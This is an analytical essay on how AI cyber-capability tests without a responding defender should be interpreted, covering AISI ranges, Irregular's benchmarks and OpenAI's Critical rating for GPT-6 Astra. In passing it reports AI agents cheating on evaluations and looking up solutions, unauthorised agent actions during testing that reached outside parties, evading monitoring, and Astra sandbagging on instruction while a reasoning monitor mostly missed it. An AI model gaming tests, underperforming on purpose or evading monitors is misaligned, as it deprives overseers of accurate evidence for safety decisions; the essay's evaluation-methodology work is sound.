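# Capability Tests in Which the Opponent Cannot Respond: What They Show and How to Report Them

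## What it means to test a system against an opponent that cannot respond

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network, The Last Ones, from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the network had no defenders or defensive tools, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off security alerts.

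AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. The test could not show whether the model could do the same to a well-defended system. Many capability tests are similar. They measure how well a system performs a task that an opponent would try to stop in real use, but the opponent is absent from the test or unable to respond.

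The *system under test* is the model, agent, defence or weapon whose capability the evaluator is measuring. Its *opponent* is whoever would want it to fail in real use, such as a network's defenders if the system is a hacking agent, an attacker if it is a defence, a rival player if it plays games, or a rival campaign if it persuades voters. In an *uncontested test*, the opponent does not respond to what the system does. In a *contested test*, an opponent can notice what the system does and act against it. An uncontested test may still be very hard, just as a good safe is hard to crack even when nobody is there to stop the burglar.

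### The vocabulary of cyber testing

Much of the recent evidence comes from hacking tests of AI agents, which are language models that run commands and use software tools without a person choosing each step. The simplest such test is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a format that people also play competitively. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes a player connecting to a vulnerable server and scoring by finding and returning a hidden string of text, the flag. A computer can grade the attempt by comparing two strings. The typical CTF runs on at most a handful of containers, which are isolated software environments simpler than full virtual machines, all of them visible to one another. Ghanem says it is very hard to find a CTF with good defensive monitoring. A less common variant, the attack-and-defence CTF, has two sides, and researchers have set AI attackers against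 AI defenders in it. CTFs are usually uncontested, but because of this variant the label alone does not prove that a given test was.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence. Most of the market for ranges is in training people. Ghanem distinguishes a range from a CTF because it resembles the systems the evaluator cares about, has a layout the attacker must explore, and measures effects beyond finding a hidden string, such as whether the attacker got the data out. He said in 2025 that AISI's ranges started with the agent already having a foothold in the network.

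However, a realistic layout does not provide an active opponent. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) describes conventional ranges as static because their vulnerable machines sit idle and the environment changes only when the participant acts. It reserves "dynamic" for ranges in which other agents act independently. In Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026), an instructor at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity school, also says that ranges can often feel "static", and a Maryland official calls a range in which AI responds "pretty groundbreaking".

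A static range has no active defender, meaning a person or program that watches the network during an attack and acts to stop it. Larger organisations gather their defenders in a security operations centre, or SOC. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) describes the SOC's main work as detecting attacks, investigating alerts from security tools and judging what those alerts mean. This judgement matters because many alerts are harmless. Once an analyst decides that an alert is real, the team can disconnect a machine, cancel a stolen password or start looking for whatever else the intruder touched.

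### Five levels of opposition

Between an empty network and a skilled, learning enemy there are several intermediate cases, and evaluators have built tests at most of them.

1. *A passive target.* Nothing on the target changes except through the system's own actions. Ordinary CTF servers belong here, and so does The Last Ones.

2. *Fixed defences.* Somebody set up protections before the test, such as patches and access rules, and they stay as they are. FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the AI security company Irregular, sets models against real phones, databases and hosted services with their usual protections in place, as Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) reports. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) starts an agent on a machine that an attacker has already entered, and tests whether it can install itself and stay there in spite of preconfigured security controls.

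3. *Automatic reactions.* Software on the target responds to what the system does, by rule. The usual example is endpoint protection, which runs on each computer and blocks or removes programs that look malicious. AISI's later range Zero Energy had endpoint protection but no SOC, and neither people nor AI responded to incidents, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

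4. *A live opponent acting during the run.* Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues placed AI defenders inside ranges while an AI attacker was at work, with instructions to secure machines, look for intrusions and respond. They tried a single defender at a bottleneck in the network, a separate defender on every machine, and one defender with full control of all the machines.

5. *An opponent who also adapts between attempts.* This opponent studies earlier attempts and changes its approach before the next one. Such tests of language-model agents are rare, and *CyberPersistBench* lists defenders who keep adapting among the things it does not model. The nearest cases come from abstract simulations such as CyberBattleSim, in which researchers trained attacking and defending programs together, so that each side had to cope with the other's improvements.

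Suppose an agent has stolen an administrator's password. On a passive target, it logs in and continues. Fixed defences may refuse the login because it comes from the wrong machine, but the agent can look for a way around them for as long as its budget allows. Endpoint protection may delete the program the agent was going to use next, but the agent can keep trying other programs. A live defender who notices the deletion can investigate how the program got there, change the password and disconnect the machine, so the agent loses access it had already gained. A defender who adapts between attempts will have blocked that way of stealing passwords before the agent tries again.

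A test is contested when the system faces a live opponent, not just automatic reactions. Endpoint software does react, but it follows rules set in advance, and on a range like Zero Energy no one follows up on its alerts. The distinction is slightly blurred because some security products can disconnect a machine from the network without human approval, so it matters a good deal which automatic reactions the evaluators had enabled.

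A higher level is not always a harder test. In one scenario that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran, a small model playing the defender spotted the attacker quickly, but then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took as many machines as it did with no defender. A well-patched network with no defender could easily have been harder to attack.

### What "defended" leaves open

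Writers use "defended" and "hardened" for systems with anything from fixed defences to an opponent that responds. The defence evaluation in *CyberPersistBench* consists of preconfigured controls and planned disruptions to the system. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a defended network includes an AI agent that counters the attacker. Both usages are reasonable, but a success rate against one kind of defence is little help in predicting the rate against the other.

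Reporting on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how easily descriptions of a target's defences can go wrong. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the two models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run, and press reports described the range as hardened. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says that the capabilities it observed in the model did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". These statements describe different targets, so they do not contradict each other as they seem to, but readers cannot tell from the word "hardened" how the targets differed. Mathur's newspaper account, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, erred in the other direction by calling Zero Energy "weakly defended", which was AISI's description of The Last Ones.

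Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. A reader who took "hardened" to include such a team would have misread the results as such evidence.

Monitoring causes a similar confusion. Irregular fits FrontierCyber's targets with tripwires, such as planted files and an app with a unique name. A model that mentions the app has probably seen something it should not have been able to see. The tripwires inform the graders, but nobody uses them to stop the model, so they don't increase the opposition it faces. The word "monitored" can therefore mislead as much as "defended" unless the writer adds who received the alerts and what they could do about them.

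### Who looks better than they should

The missing opponent gives an advantage to the system under test, and which side that is depends on the test.

A passive target makes an attacker look more capable than it is, because the attacker can scan every machine, guess passwords noisily and leave its tools behind without penalty. Ghanem says the first thing he would want to check is probably whether a model can avoid getting caught by a monitoring system. This skill seems to be separate from the others. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for Sol. A test that did not require evasion would have missed how little that skill had improved.

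Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks can make it look stronger than it is. For example, an evaluator might replay five hundred known tricks against a filter meant to stop a chatbot from answering dangerous requests, and the filter might block 490. A real attacker would look at the refusals, work out what the filter reacts to and write a new trick, but the list contains no attacks written this way. A related test, *SecRespond* (2026), gives an AI agent a disk snapshot from a network that an intruder has already compromised and grades the agent's incident report. A snapshot is a fair way to test how well the agent investigates a break-in afterwards, which is a real part of a defender's job. But the intruder cannot delete a log while the agent is reading or come back in through a second entrance, so a good score shows less about how the agent would cope with an intruder who is still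 in the network.

Systems that play games or persuade people look stronger in tests where their rivals are fixed or absent. A game-playing program may beat a fixed set of opponents a thousand times without any of them studying the recorded games for weaknesses. A persuasive message may shift opinions in an experiment where participants hear only that message. In a campaign, the other side would answer it and compete for the same people's attention.

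A test against an opponent that cannot respond can mislead readers about the capability of either side. If an AI agent breaks into a network while the security staff are off duty, the result makes the agent look stronger than it would be against the full organisation, and makes the organisation look weaker than it is.

### Why evaluators leave the opponent out

Evaluators mostly know all this, but they have practical reasons for testing without an opponent, most obviously limited time and staff. AISI often gets only a short period with a new model before its release, which Ghanem says is why it committed early to automated tests. He also says the people who could build realistic defended ranges are busy defending real systems, which he thinks is probably a good thing. Human defenders would also have to be present throughout the runs, and GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took a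 median of 42.6 hours each, Help Net Security reports.

A real organisation's network would be the most obvious source of real defenders, but testing on one is unsafe. AISI ran its Zero Energy tests with the internet off. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, counts roughly 30 disclosures of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, made by four AI companies between July and October 2026. It says that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. In Anthropic's case, the test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding, although the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. These incidents are a strong reason to seal test networks but a weak reason to leave out defenders, because evaluators can put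 defenders inside a sealed network, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did.

Repeatability is a harder problem. An evaluator can restore a passive network to the same state before every run. This prevents problems like the one described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, where one AI model used progress that a different model had made earlier on the same target. The evaluator can't reset a human defender, who remembers earlier attacks and may get tired after several runs. AI defenders can start afresh each time, but they don't behave identically from run to run. When two runs end differently, the evaluator has to work out which side caused the difference.

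The same problem affects comparisons between models. If the defender improves between tests, a new attacking model might score lower than an old one only because it faced a better opponent. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that evaluators who track progress should compare models under the same protocol and over the same range of computing budgets. To keep FrontierCyber evaluations comparable, Irregular pins each one to a snapshot of the exact targets, versions and scoring rules.

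Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count that property as an advantage. If attackers and defenders both improve as AI improves, the test stays difficult without a redesign. A fixed target is better for comparing models, but only until the best ones all reach the top score. In April, AISI wrote that environments without defences would soon be too easy to tell the most capable models apart, and it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. RAND likewise says that evaluations of offensive hacking should go beyond CTFs and passive vulnerable systems and include active defenders.

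## Stating the claim the test is meant to support

Until tests with active defenders become common, most claims about AI attackers will rest on tests without them. How much that matters depends on the claim. Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's undefended network in 3 of 10 attempts. This is good evidence that the model can carry a long attack through to the end, but much weaker evidence that it could do the same at a bank whose security staff are watching. Because the same test supports these claims to different degrees, there is little point in asking whether the test itself is valid.

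Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, developed this idea into argument-based validity. In this approach, validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score. Anyone using a score writes down each step from the score to the conclusion and the assumption behind it, then looks for evidence about those assumptions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies the approach to machine learning and writes it as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M together with assumptions A implies an inference I. Its procedure is to define the inference, list the conditions it needs, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. An evaluator who cannot show that a result carries over to defended networks can therefore still publish it with a narrower claim.

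Many benchmark papers skip this work. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Just 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so practice may have improved since.

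### From score to decision

Kane's scheme has four steps: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision.

Scoring goes wrong when the grader gives credit for something other than the skill being tested. ExploitBench, for example, tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from memory and broke in through that. OpenAI warns that such recall may have inflated the model's perfect score.

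Generalization means using the observed score to estimate the score expected over endless further attempts of the same kind. If sᵢ is 1 when attempt i succeeds and 0 when it fails, the observed rate is p̂ = (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n, and the expected rate p is the average of s over those endless attempts. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for treating p̂ as an estimate of p: the system did not train on the test items, the items are independent samples from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. With 3 successes in 10, a standard 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 7% to 65%. All ten attempts were on one network, The Last Ones, so p is the success rate on that network. Estimating the rate on simulated company networks in general would require testing a sample of them.

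Extrapolation goes from the expected score on the test's tasks to performance in the conditions the claim is about. It assumes that the success rate would stay about the same in those conditions. **This step fails when the claim is about conditions with an opponent and the test had none.** Applying the score to a network with a security team means assuming the team makes no difference, which hardly anyone believes. Running more attempts does not fix this. A thousand runs on The Last Ones would estimate p to within about three percentage points, but p would still be the success rate on an unmonitored network.

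In the decision step, expected performance is used to choose an action, such as releasing a model or restricting who may use it. This choice also depends on how serious each possible mistake would be, which the test does not measure.

Strong evidence for one step does not make up for weak evidence at another, as Kane pointed out. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds that even good evidence for every step may not combine into an argument, because separate studies often measure different things under the same name. Suppose that an agent takes over an undefended range in 60% of attempts, and that a bank knows from its own drills that its security team misses 30% of intrusions. Even if both figures are correct, their product, 18%, is not a meaningful estimate of how often the agent would succeed against the bank, because the intruders in the drills were human professionals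 trying to avoid detection, while the agent had no reason to avoid detection on the range.

Reynolds recommends checking that adjoining studies measure the same object and match in population, conditions, outcome and period. In his real example, vendors of legal research tools advertised their products as free of hallucinations because of how they were built, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

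### What "can" leaves out

A safecracker who can open a safe in an empty building may not be able to open it with a guard in the room. We can't say whether the safecracker can open the safe without specifying the circumstances. Philosophers make a similar distinction between a general ability and the ability to do something in a particular situation. A pianist locked in a room without a piano still has the general ability to play, but can't play in that room.

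The same goes for machines. If a perfect filter blocked every dangerous answer from a chatbot, the underlying model would keep its general ability to produce such answers, but the filtered product would lack the specific ability. Similarly, a security team can stop a hacking agent from breaking into a particular network without removing its general ability to hack. Both abilities are worth measuring. A developer deciding how closely to guard a model will care about the general ability, because a thief could use the model against networks with no security team. A bank will care mostly about the model's specific ability against the bank's own defenses.

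An attacker facing a watchful defender, however, needs additional skills, such as staying unnoticed and recovering after losing access. An uncontested test doesn't require these skills, so a high score doesn't show whether the system has them. For this reason, not every uncontested test should be treated as a measure of general ability that opponents merely suppress.

Ten runs on an unwatched network fit "can take over company networks" and "can take over company networks that nobody is watching" equally well, so we cannot tell from them alone which description is right. Reynolds traces this problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that any set of observations fits rival generalizations that disagree only about cases nobody has observed yet. Deciding between the two descriptions of the network results requires a test with a defender.

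The system's success also depends on its prompt, tools and budget, and on whether it tries. A capability claim should therefore specify the system and its setup, the task, the opposition and the success rate. "Mythos can hack companies" leaves out the setup, the opposition and the success rate, and describes the task only vaguely.

### Five claims and what they need

*Success in the tested conditions* is the most modest claim. It requires sound scoring and, if it includes a rate, enough attempts, but it doesn't require adding an opponent. One genuine success is enough to show that the system can sometimes do the task.

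To support a claim of *success against defended targets*, evaluators need either attempts against defenders who resemble the target's, or a measurement of how much defenders lower the success rate and some reason to think the target's defenders are similar to the ones measured. An uncontested success rate is only the starting point for the second approach.

A claim of *inability* needs evidence that the evaluator elicited the system's best performance. The missing opponent matters less here, because a system that fails without an opponent would rarely do better against one, as the next section explains more precisely. More often, the problem is that the system could have done better in the test itself. OpenAI calls its evaluations of Astra a lower bound, since better prompts, more training or longer runs could bring out more ability. Refusals can also hide ability. On 60 multiple-choice questions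 about making biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%, but counting its refusals as correct answers raised its score to 90%. A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do so on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, though the same monitor caught the older GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time.

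*A ranking or trend* needs the same tasks, rules and budgets for every model. Irregular kept the tasks the same by running Astra and Sol on one snapshot of its FrontierCyber benchmark, where Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. To apply the ranking to defended targets, a reader also needs evidence that the order would be the same there.

The evidence on whether a ranking carries over to other tasks is mixed. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, agreed as closely as rankings on benchmarks for the same ability. In some cases a shared format, such as the scoring method, produced closer agreement than a shared ability did. This makes it harder to tell which ability a benchmark measures, but it gives some support for extending a ranking,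 because a model that leads on one kind of task will probably lead on others. However, Irregular's evasion scores barely changed between Sol and Astra while the other scores rose, so a lead can nearly disappear on the skill that matters most against defenders. A ranking also doesn't show how much of its success either model would keep against defenders who can respond.

A claim of *crossing a policy threshold* needs an argument that connects the scores to the wording of the threshold, and a decision about who bears the burden of proof. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level, and it tightened security on that basis. By September 1, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believed the model had reached that level. The first statement needs far less evidence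 than the second. Uncontested tests are well suited to supporting the first, since a strong result without defenders is a sensible reason to stop assuming that a model is safe.

### Hazard and risk

None of these five claims is about risk, though people often read them that way. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that a risk assessment normally has three parts. Hazard identification names what could go wrong, frequency analysis estimates how often it will happen, and consequence analysis estimates how bad it will be. Choosing a dangerous capability to test identifies a hazard. The score then provides part of the frequency estimate, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. The rest depends on whether the tool saves attackers money, lets them attack more victims at once, needs little expertise and gets past existing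 defences.

One of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's examples is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Language models write such emails well, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing the emails was probably not what limited the criminals, but they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the models.

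These figures describe the chatbots of 2023 and are a poor guide to agents that find new security flaws by themselves. The distinction between hazard and risk still holds, and it means the lack of an opponent matters more. An uncontested score leaves out defenders' effect not only on whether an attack succeeds, but also on whether criminals find the tool worth using and how much damage they do before somebody stops them.

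OpenAI keeps the two questions partly separate. After rating Astra's capability, it considers specific catastrophes, such as self-spreading malware in a widely used system or a multibillion-dollar intrusion into international finance. For each, it asks whether the model would reduce the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. Each has two alternative conditions.

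| Level | A model qualifies if it can... | ...or if it can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | automate end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets | automate the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities |
| Critical | produce working zero-day exploits, at every level of severity, for many critical systems that are hardened and in real use, with no human help | devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal |

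A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about, and an exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw. At the High level, the model must also remove an existing bottleneck to scaling cyber operations.

OpenAI explained its reasoning about the High level in *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025), which covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex. It had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each one required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It associated these skills with three benchmarks: one of professional-level CTF challenges, one of real flaws in web applications, and one of attacks on emulated networks.

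OpenAI then listed what the benchmarks missed. The CTFs did not test adaptation to an adversary, and the web flaws were only one class of target. The emulated networks had less clutter than real ones and lacked the defences and monitoring that could disrupt a model once someone discovered it. OpenAI therefore called excelling on all three benchmarks "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, meaning that the results could rule out the rating but not establish it.

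This is a good example of limiting a claim to what the evidence supports. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 11 network scenarios, and OpenAI withheld the High rating because the model was not consistent enough, so the decision did not have to rest on the absence of defenders.

The reasoning has two weak spots. A scenario counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials, which is generous because a failed attempt on a defended network might have set off an alarm. OpenAI partly addressed this on the web benchmark by measuring success on a single try, noting that consistency may help a model evade systems that look for repeated attempts. But a model can succeed on its first try and still be easy to detect.

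The other weak spot is the word "necessary", which is correct only if harmful AI attacks will need the same mix of skills as past human ones. A model that was excellent at finding flaws but poor at moving through networks could meet the second High condition as written and still fall short on the benchmarks.

### What the Critical rating of Astra rests on

OpenAI had treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time by February 2026. Astra, released that September, was its first Critical one. The main results that OpenAI reports in Astra's system card are these:

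| Evaluation | What Astra had to do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8 | 100% |
| ExploitBench, internal port | Exploit V8 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff | Far more successes than Sol; found and used two zero-days |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 compiled programs function without their source code | 99.2% within four tries |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 targets |
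| Expert-led tests | Find and exploit unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating-system kernel | Working exploits for both |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and hardware | 86 of 226 challenges |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long, multi-stage attacks | 9 of 10 scenarios at least once; 59% average success |

The card describes no live defender in any of these tests. Irregular's separate set of evasion tasks comes closest. So the Critical rating is based on uncontested tests, many of them against targets with fixed defences.

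For the condition about zero-day exploits, an uncontested test reproduces the real task fairly well, because developing an exploit is also uncontested in practice. An attacker who wants to break a popular browser can download a copy and work on it in private for weeks without the browser's maker knowing. The opponent can respond later, when the attacker uses the exploit and somebody may notice, or when the maker finds and fixes the flaw.

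The expert-led tests are the best evidence for this condition. OpenAI's staff supervised the model for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. In the browser test, Astra had a working exploit after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the public version. In the operating-system test, it went from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

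The word "many" is the doubtful part of the claim, because one browser and one kernel are a small sample of critical systems and the other results only partly make up for that. Irregular reports that Astra found zero-days in several widely used products, but in one browser challenge the test setup had disabled the sandbox, a protection that a real attacker would also have had to defeat. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in FrontierCyber's hardest tier. The evidence is therefore weak as a measure of how many hardened systems Astra can break, but OpenAI's conclusion is still reasonable for a decision about safeguards, where wrongly withholding the rating could do much more harm than wrongly applying it.

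The condition about end-to-end attacks differs because such attacks take place on somebody's network, where defenders may respond. The long scenarios in CyScenarioBench do not show how Astra would fare if they did. OpenAI does not say outright which condition Astra met, but its plain-language summary closely matches the one about zero-day exploits: the model can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. The Critical rating therefore does not establish that Astra can defeat a company's security team.

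"Hardened" has more than one meaning, which makes that misreading easy. In December 2025, OpenAI described a hardened target as one with defences and monitoring that could disrupt the model. The hardened browser and kernel of September 2026 had strong built-in protections, but nobody was monitoring them. Reynolds warns about this kind of mismatch, in which the same word is used to link studies of different things.

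The Astra card includes contested tests, but Astra is the defender in them. To measure how well the model resists requests for harmful help, OpenAI used attackers that could read its answers and change their approach over several turns. When an attacker had n attempts, Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. None of the tests behind Astra's cybersecurity rating gave the opponent a comparable chance to respond.

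## Working out which way the result is biased

An uncontested test makes a system look more capable than it would be in a real contest, but a small budget, poor tools or a clumsy prompt can make it look less capable than it is. Whether the published figure is too high or too low depends on which error is larger.

### A small model

Let V(s, o) be the success rate of system s against opponent o. A system is a model together with its prompts, tools and budget, so one model can be part of many systems. Let o₀ be the passive opponent, who does nothing. An uncontested test measures a success rate m, which estimates V(s, o₀) for the one system the evaluator used.

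Let B(o) be the best rate that any setup of the same model could achieve against opponent o within an agreed budget, and let o₀ be the opponent that does nothing. Suppose the opponent wants to make B(o) as low as possible and is free to do nothing. Its best choice, o*, then gives B(o*) ≤ B(o₀), because it could have chosen o₀ instead.

The measured rate and the contested rate both fall short of the ceiling B(o₀), for different reasons:

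- The *elicitation shortfall*, e = B(o₀) − m, is what the evaluator failed to get out of the system. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* uses "elicitation" for the work of finding out everything a model can do, for example with better prompts or access to tools.
- The *response loss*, r = B(o₀) − B(o*), is what the opponent takes away by responding.

Subtracting one from the other gives m − B(o*) = r − e. **The test overstates the contested success rate by the response loss minus the elicitation shortfall.**

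Suppose an agent takes over an undefended network in 30% of attempts, and would succeed in 50% with better tools. Then e is 20 points. If good defenders would cut the 50% to 5%, r is 45 points and the published 30% is 25 points too high. But if weak defenders would cut it only to 40%, r is 10 points and the published figure is 10 points too low, even though nobody defended the network in the test.

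The same reasoning applies when the system under test is a defence. For a chatbot's filter, V is the share of attacks it blocks, and the passive opponent is an attacker who replays a fixed list of tricks. An attacker who can invent new tricks can still use the old ones, so if they choose well, V is never higher than it was against the list. Game researchers study a quantity closely related to r, called the exploitability of a fixed strategy.

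The formula leaves out chance, which matters a lot with only ten attempts. It also assumes that the grader counts only real successes. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In one test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an agent collected 19 of 27 flags on a practice network, but it had looked up published solutions. The researchers could verify only 14 of the flags. Such undeserved credit adds to the overstatement, whatever r and e are.

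### Why failure tells us more than success

The contested rate, B(o*), is at most m + e, because it cannot exceed B(o₀), which equals m + e. The model gives no other useful bound. Even if a system succeeds in every uncontested attempt, its best rate against a good defender could be anything from 0% to 100%, so we need further evidence to conclude that its success would carry over to defended targets.

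Failure in the test can predict failure against a well-chosen defence. If m is zero and e is at most 3 percentage points, the system will succeed in at most 3% of attempts against such a defence on the same network. If nobody knows how large e is, the failure shows very little about how the system would do against that defence.

On AISI's range The Last Ones, a low token limit could make a capable model look incapable. (Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.) AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview than the one in the April report took over the whole network in 6 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could finish the range with fewer than 30 million. An evaluator who stopped every run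 at 10 million would have recorded 0% for a model that could manage about 60%, an elicitation shortfall of about 60 percentage points, and would have been wrong to claim that the model couldn't take over the network.

The inference also requires the task to stay the same. In this model, fixed defences such as patches are part of the task rather than the opponent's response. A system that fails on a well-patched network with no defenders might still succeed on a badly patched one with a security team.

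### A template for arguing inability

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote the template.

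The template starts from a specific danger, such as a model helping a technical person with no security expertise to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It then uses proxy tasks to stand in for that danger, in this case two sets of CTF challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Each set has a pass mark based on how well people at different skill levels would do. If the model cannot bring the non-expert up to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice on either set, the developer concludes this danger is not a concern.

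These challenges include no defender, which is acceptable for this argument. Goemans and colleagues define inability as being unable to do something "even absent any safeguards", so the argument does not rely on the developer's own restrictions, such as refusals. An undefended target makes the attacker's job easier still. Because a passive opponent is the easiest kind, using one fits Goemans and colleagues' recommendation to test the easiest dangerous scenarios first, since a model that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones.

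The argument depends heavily on a separate claim in the template, that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model (in other words, that e is small). Goemans and colleagues divide this claim into two parts, one ruling out ordinary under-elicitation, where the evaluators did not try hard enough, and the other ruling out sandbagging, where the model underperforms on purpose.

How hard evaluators need to try depends on the attacker they have in mind. For an unskilled attacker, limited effort may be enough. Under the most demanding standard, evaluators give the model tools, build an agent around it and fine-tune it (train it further on examples of the task). They improve this setup on a separate set of practice tasks until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little gain. Even then, Goemans and colleagues accept that a state might have better training data than the evaluators,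 or that outsiders might keep an improvement secret. They suggest setting the pass mark low enough to allow for this. In the notation above, a developer should require m plus a generous allowance for e to stay below the danger level.

They wrote in 2024 that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. GPT-6 Astra has since done it when instructed to, and OpenAI's monitor usually missed it. Evaluators can therefore no longer assume that models are unable to sandbag, although this does not show that models do so by choice.

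Inability claims also go out of date. RAND found that its harder CTF challenges were very difficult for novices and for technical users who had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. It reports that people with no security expertise can now solve all of them in under an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both the model and the tool changed, so it isn't clear how much of the earlier failure was due to poor elicitation, though this hardly matters to someone relying on the 2025 result.

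### How large the shortfall can be

Computing budget is the part of e that evaluators have measured best. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI warned that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or about five points per doubling.

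Attackers could easily afford these budgets. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluators spend much more in total because they must run many tasks several times each, which an attacker interested in one target doesn't have to do.

A fixed token budget limits models most on long tasks, because those need the most tokens. AISI summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, AISI estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. So a low cap is especially misleading as evidence that a model cannot carry out a long attack from start to finish.

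Evaluators sometimes accept a shortfall on purpose. AISI used the 2.5-million-token cap in its May report so that it could compare models over time, and it said that the cap understates what they can do. Of the six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time under the cap, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. The strongest models now do so well on these tasks without the cap that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them, and few failures remain as evidence of inability.

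An evaluator can check whether a token budget is large enough by plotting success against tokens spent and seeing whether the curve has flattened. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* treats a curve as nearly flat if, judging by the last doubling, another tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By this rule, all ten models tested on AISI's CTF tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were three of the five tested on The Last Ones at 100 million. The scores of the models that were still improving are therefore lower bounds on what they could do without an opponent.

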